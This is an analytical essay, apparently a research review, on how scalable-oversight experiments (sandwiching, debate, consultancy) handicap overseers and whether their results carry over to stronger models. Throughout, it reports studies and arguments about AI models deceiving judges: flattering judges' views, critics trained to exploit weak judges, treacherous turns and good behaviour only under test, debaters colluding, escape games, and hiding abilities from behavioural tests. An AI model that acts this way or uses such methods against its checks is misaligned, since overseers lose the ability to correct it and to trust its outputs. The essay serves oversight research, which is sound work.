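Taking away an overseer's expertise, time or information doesn't change the model. If the model is an ordinary helpful assistant, the overseer can do well just by trusting it. Samuel Bowman, lead author of the 2022 sandwiching experiment, noticed this when planning tests with weaker models as overseers. If the assistant has the same aim as the overseer and differs only in ability, the overseer should ask it for the answer and not check. A high score would then show that the assistant was good at the task, but would not measure how well the oversight worked.

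The experimenter therefore has to create a conflict as well as a capability gap, and random mistakes are a poor substitute for that conflict. A reader of Bowman's proposal suggested having a weak chess program learn from a strong one that sometimes recommends a random move. In a harsher version, the bad advice would come from a program trained to lose too subtly for a weak player to notice. Bowman was unsure whether learning from unreliable advice was a problem specific to alignment.

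Mistaken advice and deliberately misleading advice call for different defences. If an adviser choosing between two answers is right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, an overseer who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But an adviser committed to one wrong answer will give it all three times, so the overseer needs checks that work even when the adviser is dishonest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol in which a person accepts a claim only after it has passed such checks, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false claim.

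### Assigning the wrong answer

Most debate and consultancy experiments create a conflict between the model and the overseer by telling the model which answer to defend. The experimenter can then choose how often the overseer faces a model arguing hard for a wrong answer, even on questions the model would have got right.

Assigning answers also lets the experimenter measure whether an AI system does better by lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares how well a system does when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, truth has an advantage of 30 points. Training a model on those verdicts would favour truthfulness, although most of its lies would succeed. In preliminary tests on school mathematics, truth's advantage grew with the judge's capability in debate but not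 in consultancy. Debates of four turns did no better than debates of two. The paper suggests looking at the worst results as well as the average, since a superhuman system could do great harm with one rare action.

Assigning a model an answer does not give it its own reason to mislead. Developers train chatbots to be truthful, so Carro and colleagues expected that two debaters might end up defending the same position in different words. They therefore required each debater to argue in line with a general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Some of the disagreement their judges saw came only from these instructions.

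A model can also defend a wrong answer without lying, if it believes the answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times and then reworded it, and treated a stance as a belief if the model stuck to it. This left 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated before a weaker model acting as judge, and were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Oddly, when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated the ones that went against the beliefs of the model that wrote them as better.

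If the first result holds for factual questions, a model assigned to argue for a falsehood is a weaker opponent than one that is sincerely mistaken. However, a simpler explanation for the result is that the judge, another chatbot, may have shared the debaters' moral views. The researchers acknowledge that a judge's own beliefs can affect the verdict.

### Human debaters who lie badly

When people play the debaters, the person assigned to lie may be bad at it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists tone of voice, eye contact and the time needed to invent a story among the signs that could expose a human liar. In the cat-or-dog game, a judge could stump the liar by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. Few experts outside law, politics and philosophy have ever practised building a consistent false account.

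Irving and Askell worried that debaters who lie badly would make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is, since a trained AI system may have no trouble lying. They wanted to know whether honesty wins when both sides play as well as possible, so experimenters would have to train the debaters and drop the weak ones before measuring the judges. Even then, there might be a better way of lying that nobody had found.

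One of their informal debates shows how a liar can be at a disadvantage. The question was how fast a quantum computer could solve boolean satisfiability, a standard problem in logic. The two experts agreed about the answer, but one had to argue that a fast method existed. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest expert pressed for details until the liar described a calculation whose probabilities did not add up to one. All the judges picked the honest expert, including several who saw only the transcript, which hid any nervousness in the liar's voice but preserved the contradictions. But the liar had to improvise, because the organisers did not let either expert take back a statement, mostly to save time. An AI system could work out a whole false account before stating any of it.

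### Mistakes and flattery

Experimenters can also let the model answer freely and study the mistakes it makes, as Bowman's team and Recchia's did. Real users encounter these mistakes, and experimenters don't have to persuade the model to defend them. However, the mistakes are not aimed at the overseer. A deceptive model would choose errors that the overseer could not check, whereas ordinary mistakes also occur where checking is easy.

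Flattery comes closer to a real conflict, because the model adapts to the person judging it. In the 2025 study, Carro and colleagues invented judges whose views clashed with the models' own, then let each model choose a side after reading a description of its judge. One model valued duty over retribution, so they described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, in both consultancy and debate.

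This is a problem for overseers who are already mistaken, because they would hear good arguments for their false beliefs. The study could not measure this harm, because its questions had no correct answers and the model that gave the verdicts was told to be objective. The debaters also knew that their task was to persuade, so agreeing with the judge was a sensible strategy. A follow-up could use factual questions, tell the model what the overseer believes, and report accuracy separately for overseers whose belief is false.

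### Training a model to win approval

Training can reward a model for misleading people even when nobody has asked the model to, as Wen and colleagues found with hurried evaluators. Training also searches for persuasive arguments more thoroughly than the methods in most debate experiments. Khan and colleagues, for example, chose from only 16 versions of each argument. An argument that the model would write once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being among 16, but in training it can become common if it keeps winning. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that debate's theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have finished learning from the judge's verdicts. The debaters in their own experiments had not.

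*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first significant gain from such training, but its debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time and were rewarded if they won with it. Two studies in 2026 avoided this. In both, a model solves a mathematics problem and commits to an answer, a copy of the model criticises the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge is not trained, and the more it favours one side, the less reward the other gets. The researchers know the correct answers but use them only to measure the results.

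In the first study, Wells and colleagues trained an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 competition problems. They compared a short and a long form of debate with letting the judge assess solutions without a critic and with training on the correct answers. All four methods improved accuracy on new problems. As the researchers had expected, both forms of debate did better than the judge alone and worse than training on the correct answers.

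However, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable after the first 50 steps of the longer debates. The critic had learned to exploit the judge, which rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver kept improving, apparently because a good solution still gave it the best chance. These results come from one set of runs from a single random starting point, and the researchers had worked more on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic.

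Kenton and colleagues ran the second study at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of a selective American mathematics competition. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below the judge's score and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

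| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic (the standard method) | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap between the standard method and training on correct answers. Two percentage points is a small gain, and the researchers attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the model's reward went on rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its highest level. This would be valuable on fuzzy tasks, where developers cannot see accuracy and so do not know when to stop training.

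To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 85 to 72 per cent, but its MCC falls to 0.20. In the experiment, the score fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

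The two studies' results are more similar than they first appear, because the critic learned to exploit the judge in both. In Kenton's early runs, the critic won almost every debate and, by the DeepMind team's own account, accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a model trained by debate will probably learn to exploit its judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way, but they acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. They also suspect that Wells's team cut its model's reasoning short because the model had nearly mastered the problems at the start.

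Kenton's team accepts a dishonest critic because developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. This is a reasonable defence of using debate to train a model, but it does not help a person who has to decide from one debate whether an answer is right.

A longer exchange helped a weaker judge more. When the researchers weakened the judge further and let the solver reply to the critic, the judge's accuracy came close to that of the normal judge without the reply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did not train its debaters and found that such replies made no difference.

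Kenton and colleagues also tried to give the model a bad motive through instructions. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and it did at first, but training brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. A critic told to confirm correct solutions also largely stopped doing so, because only objections were rewarded. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept misleading it, presumably because that was rewarded too. So training may override an instruction to mislead unless the reward happens to favour it. The researchers call this a mild test and leave for later work the harder case of models that have learned to misbehave, such as those Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, whose deception persisted through safety training.

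### Good behaviour under test

A model that exploits its judge in training at least does so where researchers can see it. As an objection to her own proposal, Cotra considered the worse possibility that a model that seeks power and can tell it is in training might act helpfully until training ends, then cause catastrophic harm. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. Weakening the overseer would not expose such a model, because it would behave well in front of the experts too.

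Cotra was very unsure how much her proposal would help with this. But she thought it likely that milder treachery would appear before the full-blown kind, and that researchers could find tasks that bring it out and study it. She also argued that few other lines of research dealt with the problem better, and that much of the danger came from more ordinary failures, which her approach was better suited to address.

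Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on her draft. Yudkowsky saw some value in sandwiching, because less gullible people can check whether a method stops a system from fooling gullible ones. But the check works only while the system is too weak to fool the checkers too and does not anticipate them. A system that expects experts to score its answers has a reason to behave well, regardless of what it would do in front of the layperson alone.

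On the treacherous turn, Yudkowsky wanted a way to see what a system was thinking. This would give developers some warning, though they might ignore it in a race, and a sufficiently capable system might learn to hide its thoughts. Hubinger believed it was too late once a model was trying to trick such tools. He wanted to use them earlier, to understand training well enough never to produce such a model. Rohin Shah, another commenter, suggested rewarding models for reaching the right answer for the right reason, which requires an overseer who can see the reasoning. Cotra was wary of this, since a model rewarded for looking good under a tool might learn only to look good. Hubinger thought the risk manageable because the training process is much worse at fooling the tools than a deceptive model would be, but Yudkowsky replied that the idea was doomed.

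Debate has a related weakness, since it sets the debaters against each other, while a misleading model would be working against the overseer. The DeepMind team points out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that two models which were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. The team hopes to prevent this by starting the training before the models are misaligned enough to collude. An experiment that gives two debaters opposite answers and a reason to win assumes that they will not collude, so it cannot test whether they would.

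An experiment with a handicapped overseer can still measure how often the overseer catches deception when it occurs, for instance from a model that researchers have trained to deceive. It could also look for Cotra's milder forms. The experimenter could give a model the same tasks twice, saying once that experts will check the answers and once that only a layperson will see them. Worse answers in the second case would be a warning, but equally good answers would be weak evidence of safety, since the model might not believe the experimenter. If it misled the layperson on one task in a thousand, an experiment with 300 tasks would have a 74 per cent chance of recording no cases. If the model was waiting until it was deployed to mislead anyone, the experiment would record no cases however many tasks it included.

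## Deciding whether a result carries over to stronger models

A result from a handicapped overseer can hold for a real one only if the handicap removes what a real overseer would lack. The table compares the four common handicaps with the list of seven things real overseers would lack.

| What a real overseer would lack | Hidden information | Limited time | No expertise | Weaker model as overseer |
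|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Partly | Partly | Reproduced | Partly |
| Time and attention | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Sight of what the model saw or did | Reproduced | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ability to follow long reasoning | Absent | Partly | Partly | Reproduced |
| Concepts | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Awareness of what is missing | Absent | Partly | Reproduced | Partly |
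| Anyone better to ask | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Hiding a text or limiting time only partly keeps facts from the overseer, because a quotation or a few more minutes can supply them. A weaker model has often been trained on the relevant facts, as most of the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested probably had been. A timer on each item makes people hurry, but it doesn't let them choose what to skip, as an overloaded reviewer must.

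A short time limit can also stop people from working through a long argument, and laypeople need longer arguments than experts do. A small model exaggerates this weakness because it has more trouble following an argument than most adults do.

Laypeople and small models lack concepts that other people already have. Hurried readers usually know that they have not read everything, but they can still be certain of a wrong verdict, as one of Wen's student programmers was. Model judges can also be overconfident, though perhaps about different things than people are. The experimenter has chosen questions that experts can answer, even though the overseers are not allowed to consult experts.

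Supervising a superhuman system would differ from supervising a very good specialist mainly because overseers would lack the concepts needed to understand its work and would have no one better to ask. No handicap fully reproduces either condition. Combining handicaps would not help, because other people would still have the knowledge the overseers lack.

### Lowering the overseer or raising the model

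Even a perfect handicap creates a capability gap by weakening the overseer, whereas progress in AI creates one by making the model more capable. The two gaps are equivalent only if their size is all that matters.

The Elo formula, which converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning, shows what this assumption implies. Suppose that an expert overseer and a model are both rated 1,600 at a task in which the model tries to get a wrong answer accepted. Each wins half the time. An experimenter now replaces the expert with a layperson rated 1,200. The model's chance of winning becomes

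1 / (1 + 10^((1,200 − 1,600)/400)) = 1 / 1.1 ≈ 91 per cent

If developers instead improve the model to 2,000 and the expert stays at 1,600, the difference is again 400 points and the answer is again 91 per cent. The answers match because the formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so the match is not evidence that real overseers and models behave this way.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, in which case the judge's own rating matters as well as the gap between judge and model. Suppose that people rated below 1,400 cannot follow an exchange of arguments. The layperson at 1,200 would then fail for a reason that does not apply to the expert at 1,600, and the experiment would make debate look worse than it is. A threshold in the model's ability would make debate look better than it is. If a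 model must reach 1,800 before it can build a long argument with a flaw that nobody can find, the 1,600 model in the experiment will never produce one, but the 2,000 model will.

Irving and Askell call their threshold "only intuition". They say that debate might neither clearly work nor clearly fail across a very wide range of judge ability, or that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. Either would make it hard to use an experiment with one group of judges to predict how debate would work for another.

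### Measuring both sides

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how overseers and their opponents change as models improve. The researchers had language models play against one another in four games, some as overseers and some as opponents trying to defeat the oversight. Each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply.

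They expected each game rating to stay flat until a model was able enough to play, then rise, and finally level off when further ability no longer helped. A counting game illustrates the last stage. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count that starts at zero, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can always win, because the opponent can reach only 17 to 20, all within four of 21. In the same way, a player who says 1, 6 or 11 can always say the next number in the sequence 1, 6, 11, 16. A child who knows this and goes first can beat any opponent, including a superhuman one. When models wrote programs to play the game, the ratings broadly followed the expected pattern.

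| Game | The overseer's job | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one killer among them | Rises | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Rises | Roughly flat |

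If only the gap in general ability mattered, the overseer's and the opponent's ratings would rise equally fast as their general ability increased. Suppose instead that 400 points of general ability add 200 points to a judge's rating but nothing to a debater's, and that the two start with even chances. Replacing the judge with one 400 points less able cuts the judge's chance of success to 24 per cent, but improving the debater by 400 points leaves it at 50 per cent. Tests with a handicapped judge would therefore make debate look less likely to work with stronger models than it is. In Backdoor Code the error would be in the opposite direction, because a weaker overseer does little worse but a stronger opponent does much better. A good result with a weak overseer in that game would be poor evidence that oversight will keep working as models improve.

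These slopes need careful interpretation. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at hiding one, so the steep line partly measures programming skill. Debate's pattern appeared on three of four sets of questions, but on the fourth both lines were mostly flat. The opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to. Every overseer was a model, so the slopes for human overseers are unknown.

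Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to predict what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next, and so on. For a final model 400 general points above the first overseer, they predicted a 51.7 per cent chance that every step would succeed in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. The figure for Debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

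### When the judge matters more than the gap

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other by training two small models to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards set by a judge that could not see the correct answers. If the gap determines how quickly a model learns to exploit its judge, a judge with a larger advantage should take at least as long to exploit.

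In one comparison planned in advance, a judge with 3 billion parameters was 6.3 times as large as the model it judged, and a judge with 7 billion was 4.9 times as large as its model. The smaller judge had the larger advantage over its model in both size and skill, but its model learned to exploit it about three times sooner. The share of wrong answers the smaller judge accepted rose from about 27 to 86 per cent, compared with a rise from 22 to 54 per cent for the larger judge.

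Across 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were less deeply exploited, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was −0.30, which could easily be chance. Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the two explanations. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model, the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant for. The one smaller judge showed no sign of a gap effect, but it could solve the problems about as well as the model it was judging.

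In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a model exploited its judge faster when they weakened the judge. Either the judge's lower ability or the wider gap between judge and model could explain this, because weakening a judge changes both. Most sandwiching experiments have this ambiguity because they vary only the overseer. To resolve it, an experimenter would have to test several overseers with each of several models, so that some pairs have similar gaps but different overseers.

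*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows why this would be worthwhile, because the gap between judge and debater did not predict which judges a critic would help. A critic helped a judge that solved 12.5 per cent of a set of visual puzzles, 50 percentage points below its debater, but did not help a judge that trailed its debater by 8.7 points on programming problems.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds, however, that when checking an answer is harder than producing a plausible one, neither a larger judge nor a more varied set of judges makes supervision trustworthy. Its remedy is to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. This would help a judge with a fair chance of solving the problem, but someone supervising a superhuman system would often have no useful answer to commit to. The evidence comes from judges who heard no opposing argument,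 and the paper treats debate as a separate way of exposing errors.

One proposal would test a model without handicapping its overseers. Developers would remove string theory from the model's training data, then ask it to do string theory research. The overseers would be capable people who know as little about string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment. The model's work could be checked against what physicists already know. The overseers would have realistic ability, and the model could be the one developers want to use. But it would be hard to remove every trace of string theory, and the model might recognise the test and behave well to appear trustworthy.

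### Just past the best humans

Cotra gives a reason to expect successful methods to carry over. Suppose similar tools let less capable people match more capable ones in several fields and at several levels of ability, and nobody used the more capable group's expertise to build them. Cotra sees no particular reason why the tools would then stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

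This is plausible because most of an overseer's work doesn't change abruptly when a model passes the best human. Someone who can check a line of a proof can still check it if its author is slightly better than the best living mathematician. The argument is also easier to accept because it covers only models slightly beyond the best human. But models may not stay in that range for long, given how quickly GPQA scores rose.

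Nobody yet has the evidence needed to show that a result carries over to stronger models. Recchia and colleagues note that researchers have found that the benefits of combining people and AI systems depend heavily on the task. While a model is below the level of the best human, it can borrow explanations from human teachers, and an expert can notice if those explanations mislead. Both advantages may disappear at once when a model passes that level.

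Experimenters could test part of Cotra's argument now. They might develop a method with school pupils and undergraduates as overseers, predict how well it will work for graduate students, and then check. If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust a similar one beyond the range of human ability.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar gamble, in which a developer trains a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, which are easy to score, and hopes that it also becomes good at predicting whether another model will scheme after deployment. People would then not have to judge the harder predictions, but only if the developer can tell in advance how the skill will generalise. Trusting an oversight method because it worked on exam questions requires the same kind of confidence about how the result will generalise.

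### The client and the lawyer

The critic who compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract was much less hopeful than Cotra, and gave an 80 per cent chance that nobody would find a solution that works across fields without major conceptual progress, though failed attempts might contribute to that progress. Similar difficulties arise when a product designer works with an engineer, or a borrower with a well-meaning mortgage salesman.

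Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem, so nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. The critic thought centuries of experience with clients and lawyers already provided plenty of evidence.

These examples show that cooperation often leaves part of the gap open, but not how large a part. Many business owners get a better contract with a lawyer than they could write alone, so they recover some of the gap. They also cannot question an earlier copy of the lawyer or set two copies to find fault with each other's drafts, as an overseer can with an AI system. On the other hand, the advisers in the critic's examples want to help. If a client struggles to get a good contract from a well-meaning lawyer, it should be harder to get one from a model that has learned to win approval by exploiting the client's mistakes.

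The disagreement also depends on the kind of work. Another commenter pointed out that checking is often far easier than inventing, and doubted that a model could propose a room-temperature superconductor that convinced people but did not work. This is a good reply for a material that a laboratory can make and test, but it is less convincing for a design with requirements that nobody has thought to state. The critic gave the example of someone who asks an AI system to design a fusion power generator and might not know to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Experts could confirm that the generator produces power as promised, but it would still not be what the client wanted.

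### Conveying what the human wants

The early commenter who criticised debate experiments for ignoring people's wishes would see the generator as a typical problem. Picking one of four answers conveys at most two bits, whereas someone who commissions a generator, a contract or a website has to convey dozens of requirements, some of which they have never put into words. High accuracy on a multiple-choice test is evidence that overseers can check claims, but does not show that they could explain what to build.

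*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* partly answers this objection, because its model must draw out what the user wants. But the simulated user started with a full list of wishes, whereas the person commissioning the generator first needs help working out what they want. To study that case, researchers would need to ask people what they think of the result after they have used it for a while, or after an expert has explained what they overlooked.

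A successful debate experiment is still useful despite the objection, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A safety reviewer may have to decide whether a particular claim about a model is true, which is close to what a debate judge does. Deciding which claims to examine is a different job, and an experiment can't test it if the researchers supply the questions.

### What no test of behaviour can show

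Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that an overseer cannot reach some conclusions however large or small the gap between the overseer and the AI. For example, an examiner who confuses red with green, but can tell both from blue, might test someone with full colour vision. If that person knows about the examiner's weakness, they can answer every question as if they shared it, and the examiner will never discover that they see more. Someone who confuses green with blue cannot hide it, because they will have to give the same answer for green and blue cards, which the examiner can tell apart. The examiner can therefore establish that a person sees every difference the examiner sees, but not that the person sees no others.

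Mahran proves a general version of this with an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks identical to the input. No other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about which inputs a model can tell apart. If a model exactly imitates a weaker one, no evaluator, however capable, can detect this from behaviour alone.

That last result is almost true by definition, but it matters in practice. A developer might argue that a model is safe because tests show it lacks some ability needed to mislead its overseers. If the tests measure only behaviour, the developer has to assume that the model was not hiding the ability.

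Mahran also points out that there is no warning when an evaluator is too crude for a task, because its passes look the same as a good evaluator's. In a sandwiching experiment, comparison with the expert reference reveals the problem. Once models surpass the experts, overseers lose that check and could keep approving work with the same confidence after their method has stopped working.

The theory only covers whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but does not guarantee it. It also assumes that the model knows what its evaluator can see and can work out the disguise, but a real model might make mistakes. Adding a different kind of evaluator can help if it detects differences that the others miss. Using a chemist, a lawyer and a program that runs the model's code together might therefore reveal more than using the best of them alone.

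### Failures, successes and rankings

Irving and Askell worried mainly about experiments that make a method look successful when it is not. They expected alignment to become harder as systems advance, so they thought a failure might be easier to believe than a success. They also thought a ranking, such as one debate format being reliably better than another, might hold for future systems even if the accuracy figures did not. And they expected some knowledge about human judges to last because humans will stay the same even if the algorithms change.

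Debate experiments give only partial support for trusting that failures will carry over. Early experiments with hurried readers and GPT-4 debaters failed, but more persuasive debaters later produced good results. Debate's failure with small models as judges was also a poor predictor of how it would work with human judges.

Whether a failure is likely to carry over to stronger models therefore depends on its cause. If the honest debater missed the decisive quotation, a more capable model may find it. If the judge could not follow a simple exchange, a more capable judge may be able to. Neither failure is much evidence about able people assisted by strong models. A failure is more worrying when the dishonest side misled skilfully, as when physicists built arguments whose flaws their opponents could not locate, because a stronger model should be able to mislead at least as well. Even then, better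 honest debaters might eventually find an answer, so such a failure shows what a method must overcome but does not prove that the method is hopeless.

Successes need the same scrutiny. If honest debaters won because their opponents lied clumsily, they will probably not keep winning against better liars. If they won because a program checked every quotation, better liars still won't get away with inventing quotations, although they may choose more misleading ones. The second result is more likely to carry over to stronger models, but only for tasks that have a text to quote.

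Rankings of oversight methods also carry over only some of the time. Debate beat consultancy with both human and model judges on several kinds of question, but it lost that advantage in the later pixel experiment after the judges had trained on both methods.

In one recent study, the ranking of two oversight methods reversed when the judges were stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two advisers resolve their disagreement step by step instead of attacking each other's case. With the weakest judges, the collaborative method did 6.3 per cent better than debate on average. With two stronger groups of judges, it did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers left out a second pair because the judges' ability made no significant difference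 with that pair.

The paper treats the result for the weakest judges as the important one, because real overseers will be much weaker than the models they supervise. This assumes that the gap between judge and model matters more than the judge's own ability. If the judge's own ability matters more, capable human experts may resemble the stronger judges, and debate would be the better choice. A developer could draw opposite conclusions from the same data depending on the assumption, so a ranking of oversight methods is trustworthy only if it has held for overseers of very different ability.

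### Questions to ask about a published study

1. Which of the seven things that real overseers lack did the study's overseers lack as well?
2. How able were the overseer and the model, each measured separately? Two studies with the same gap may have little in common if one used a small language model as the judge and the other used trained scientists.
3. Did the researchers vary both the overseer and the model? If they varied only the overseer, they cannot say whether a better model would have had the same effect as a worse overseer.
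4. If the method failed, would the cause still be there with a more capable overseer and more capable assistants? The researchers should have read the failed cases closely enough to say.
5. If the method succeeded, what prevented the model from misleading the overseer? The answer might be a check that the model could not tamper with, a lack of skill, or the fact that the model never tried.
6. Did the overseer have to explain what they wanted, or only choose between answers?
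7. If the study ranks several methods, does the order stay the same for different overseers and kinds of question? Was the losing method one that a developer would seriously consider using?
8. How would an overseer notice that the method had stopped working if there were no answer key? Possible warning signs include disagreement between overseers who worked separately and contradictions between a model's replies in separate conversations. The researchers can use their answer key to find out how many of the overseer's mistakes each sign would have revealed.
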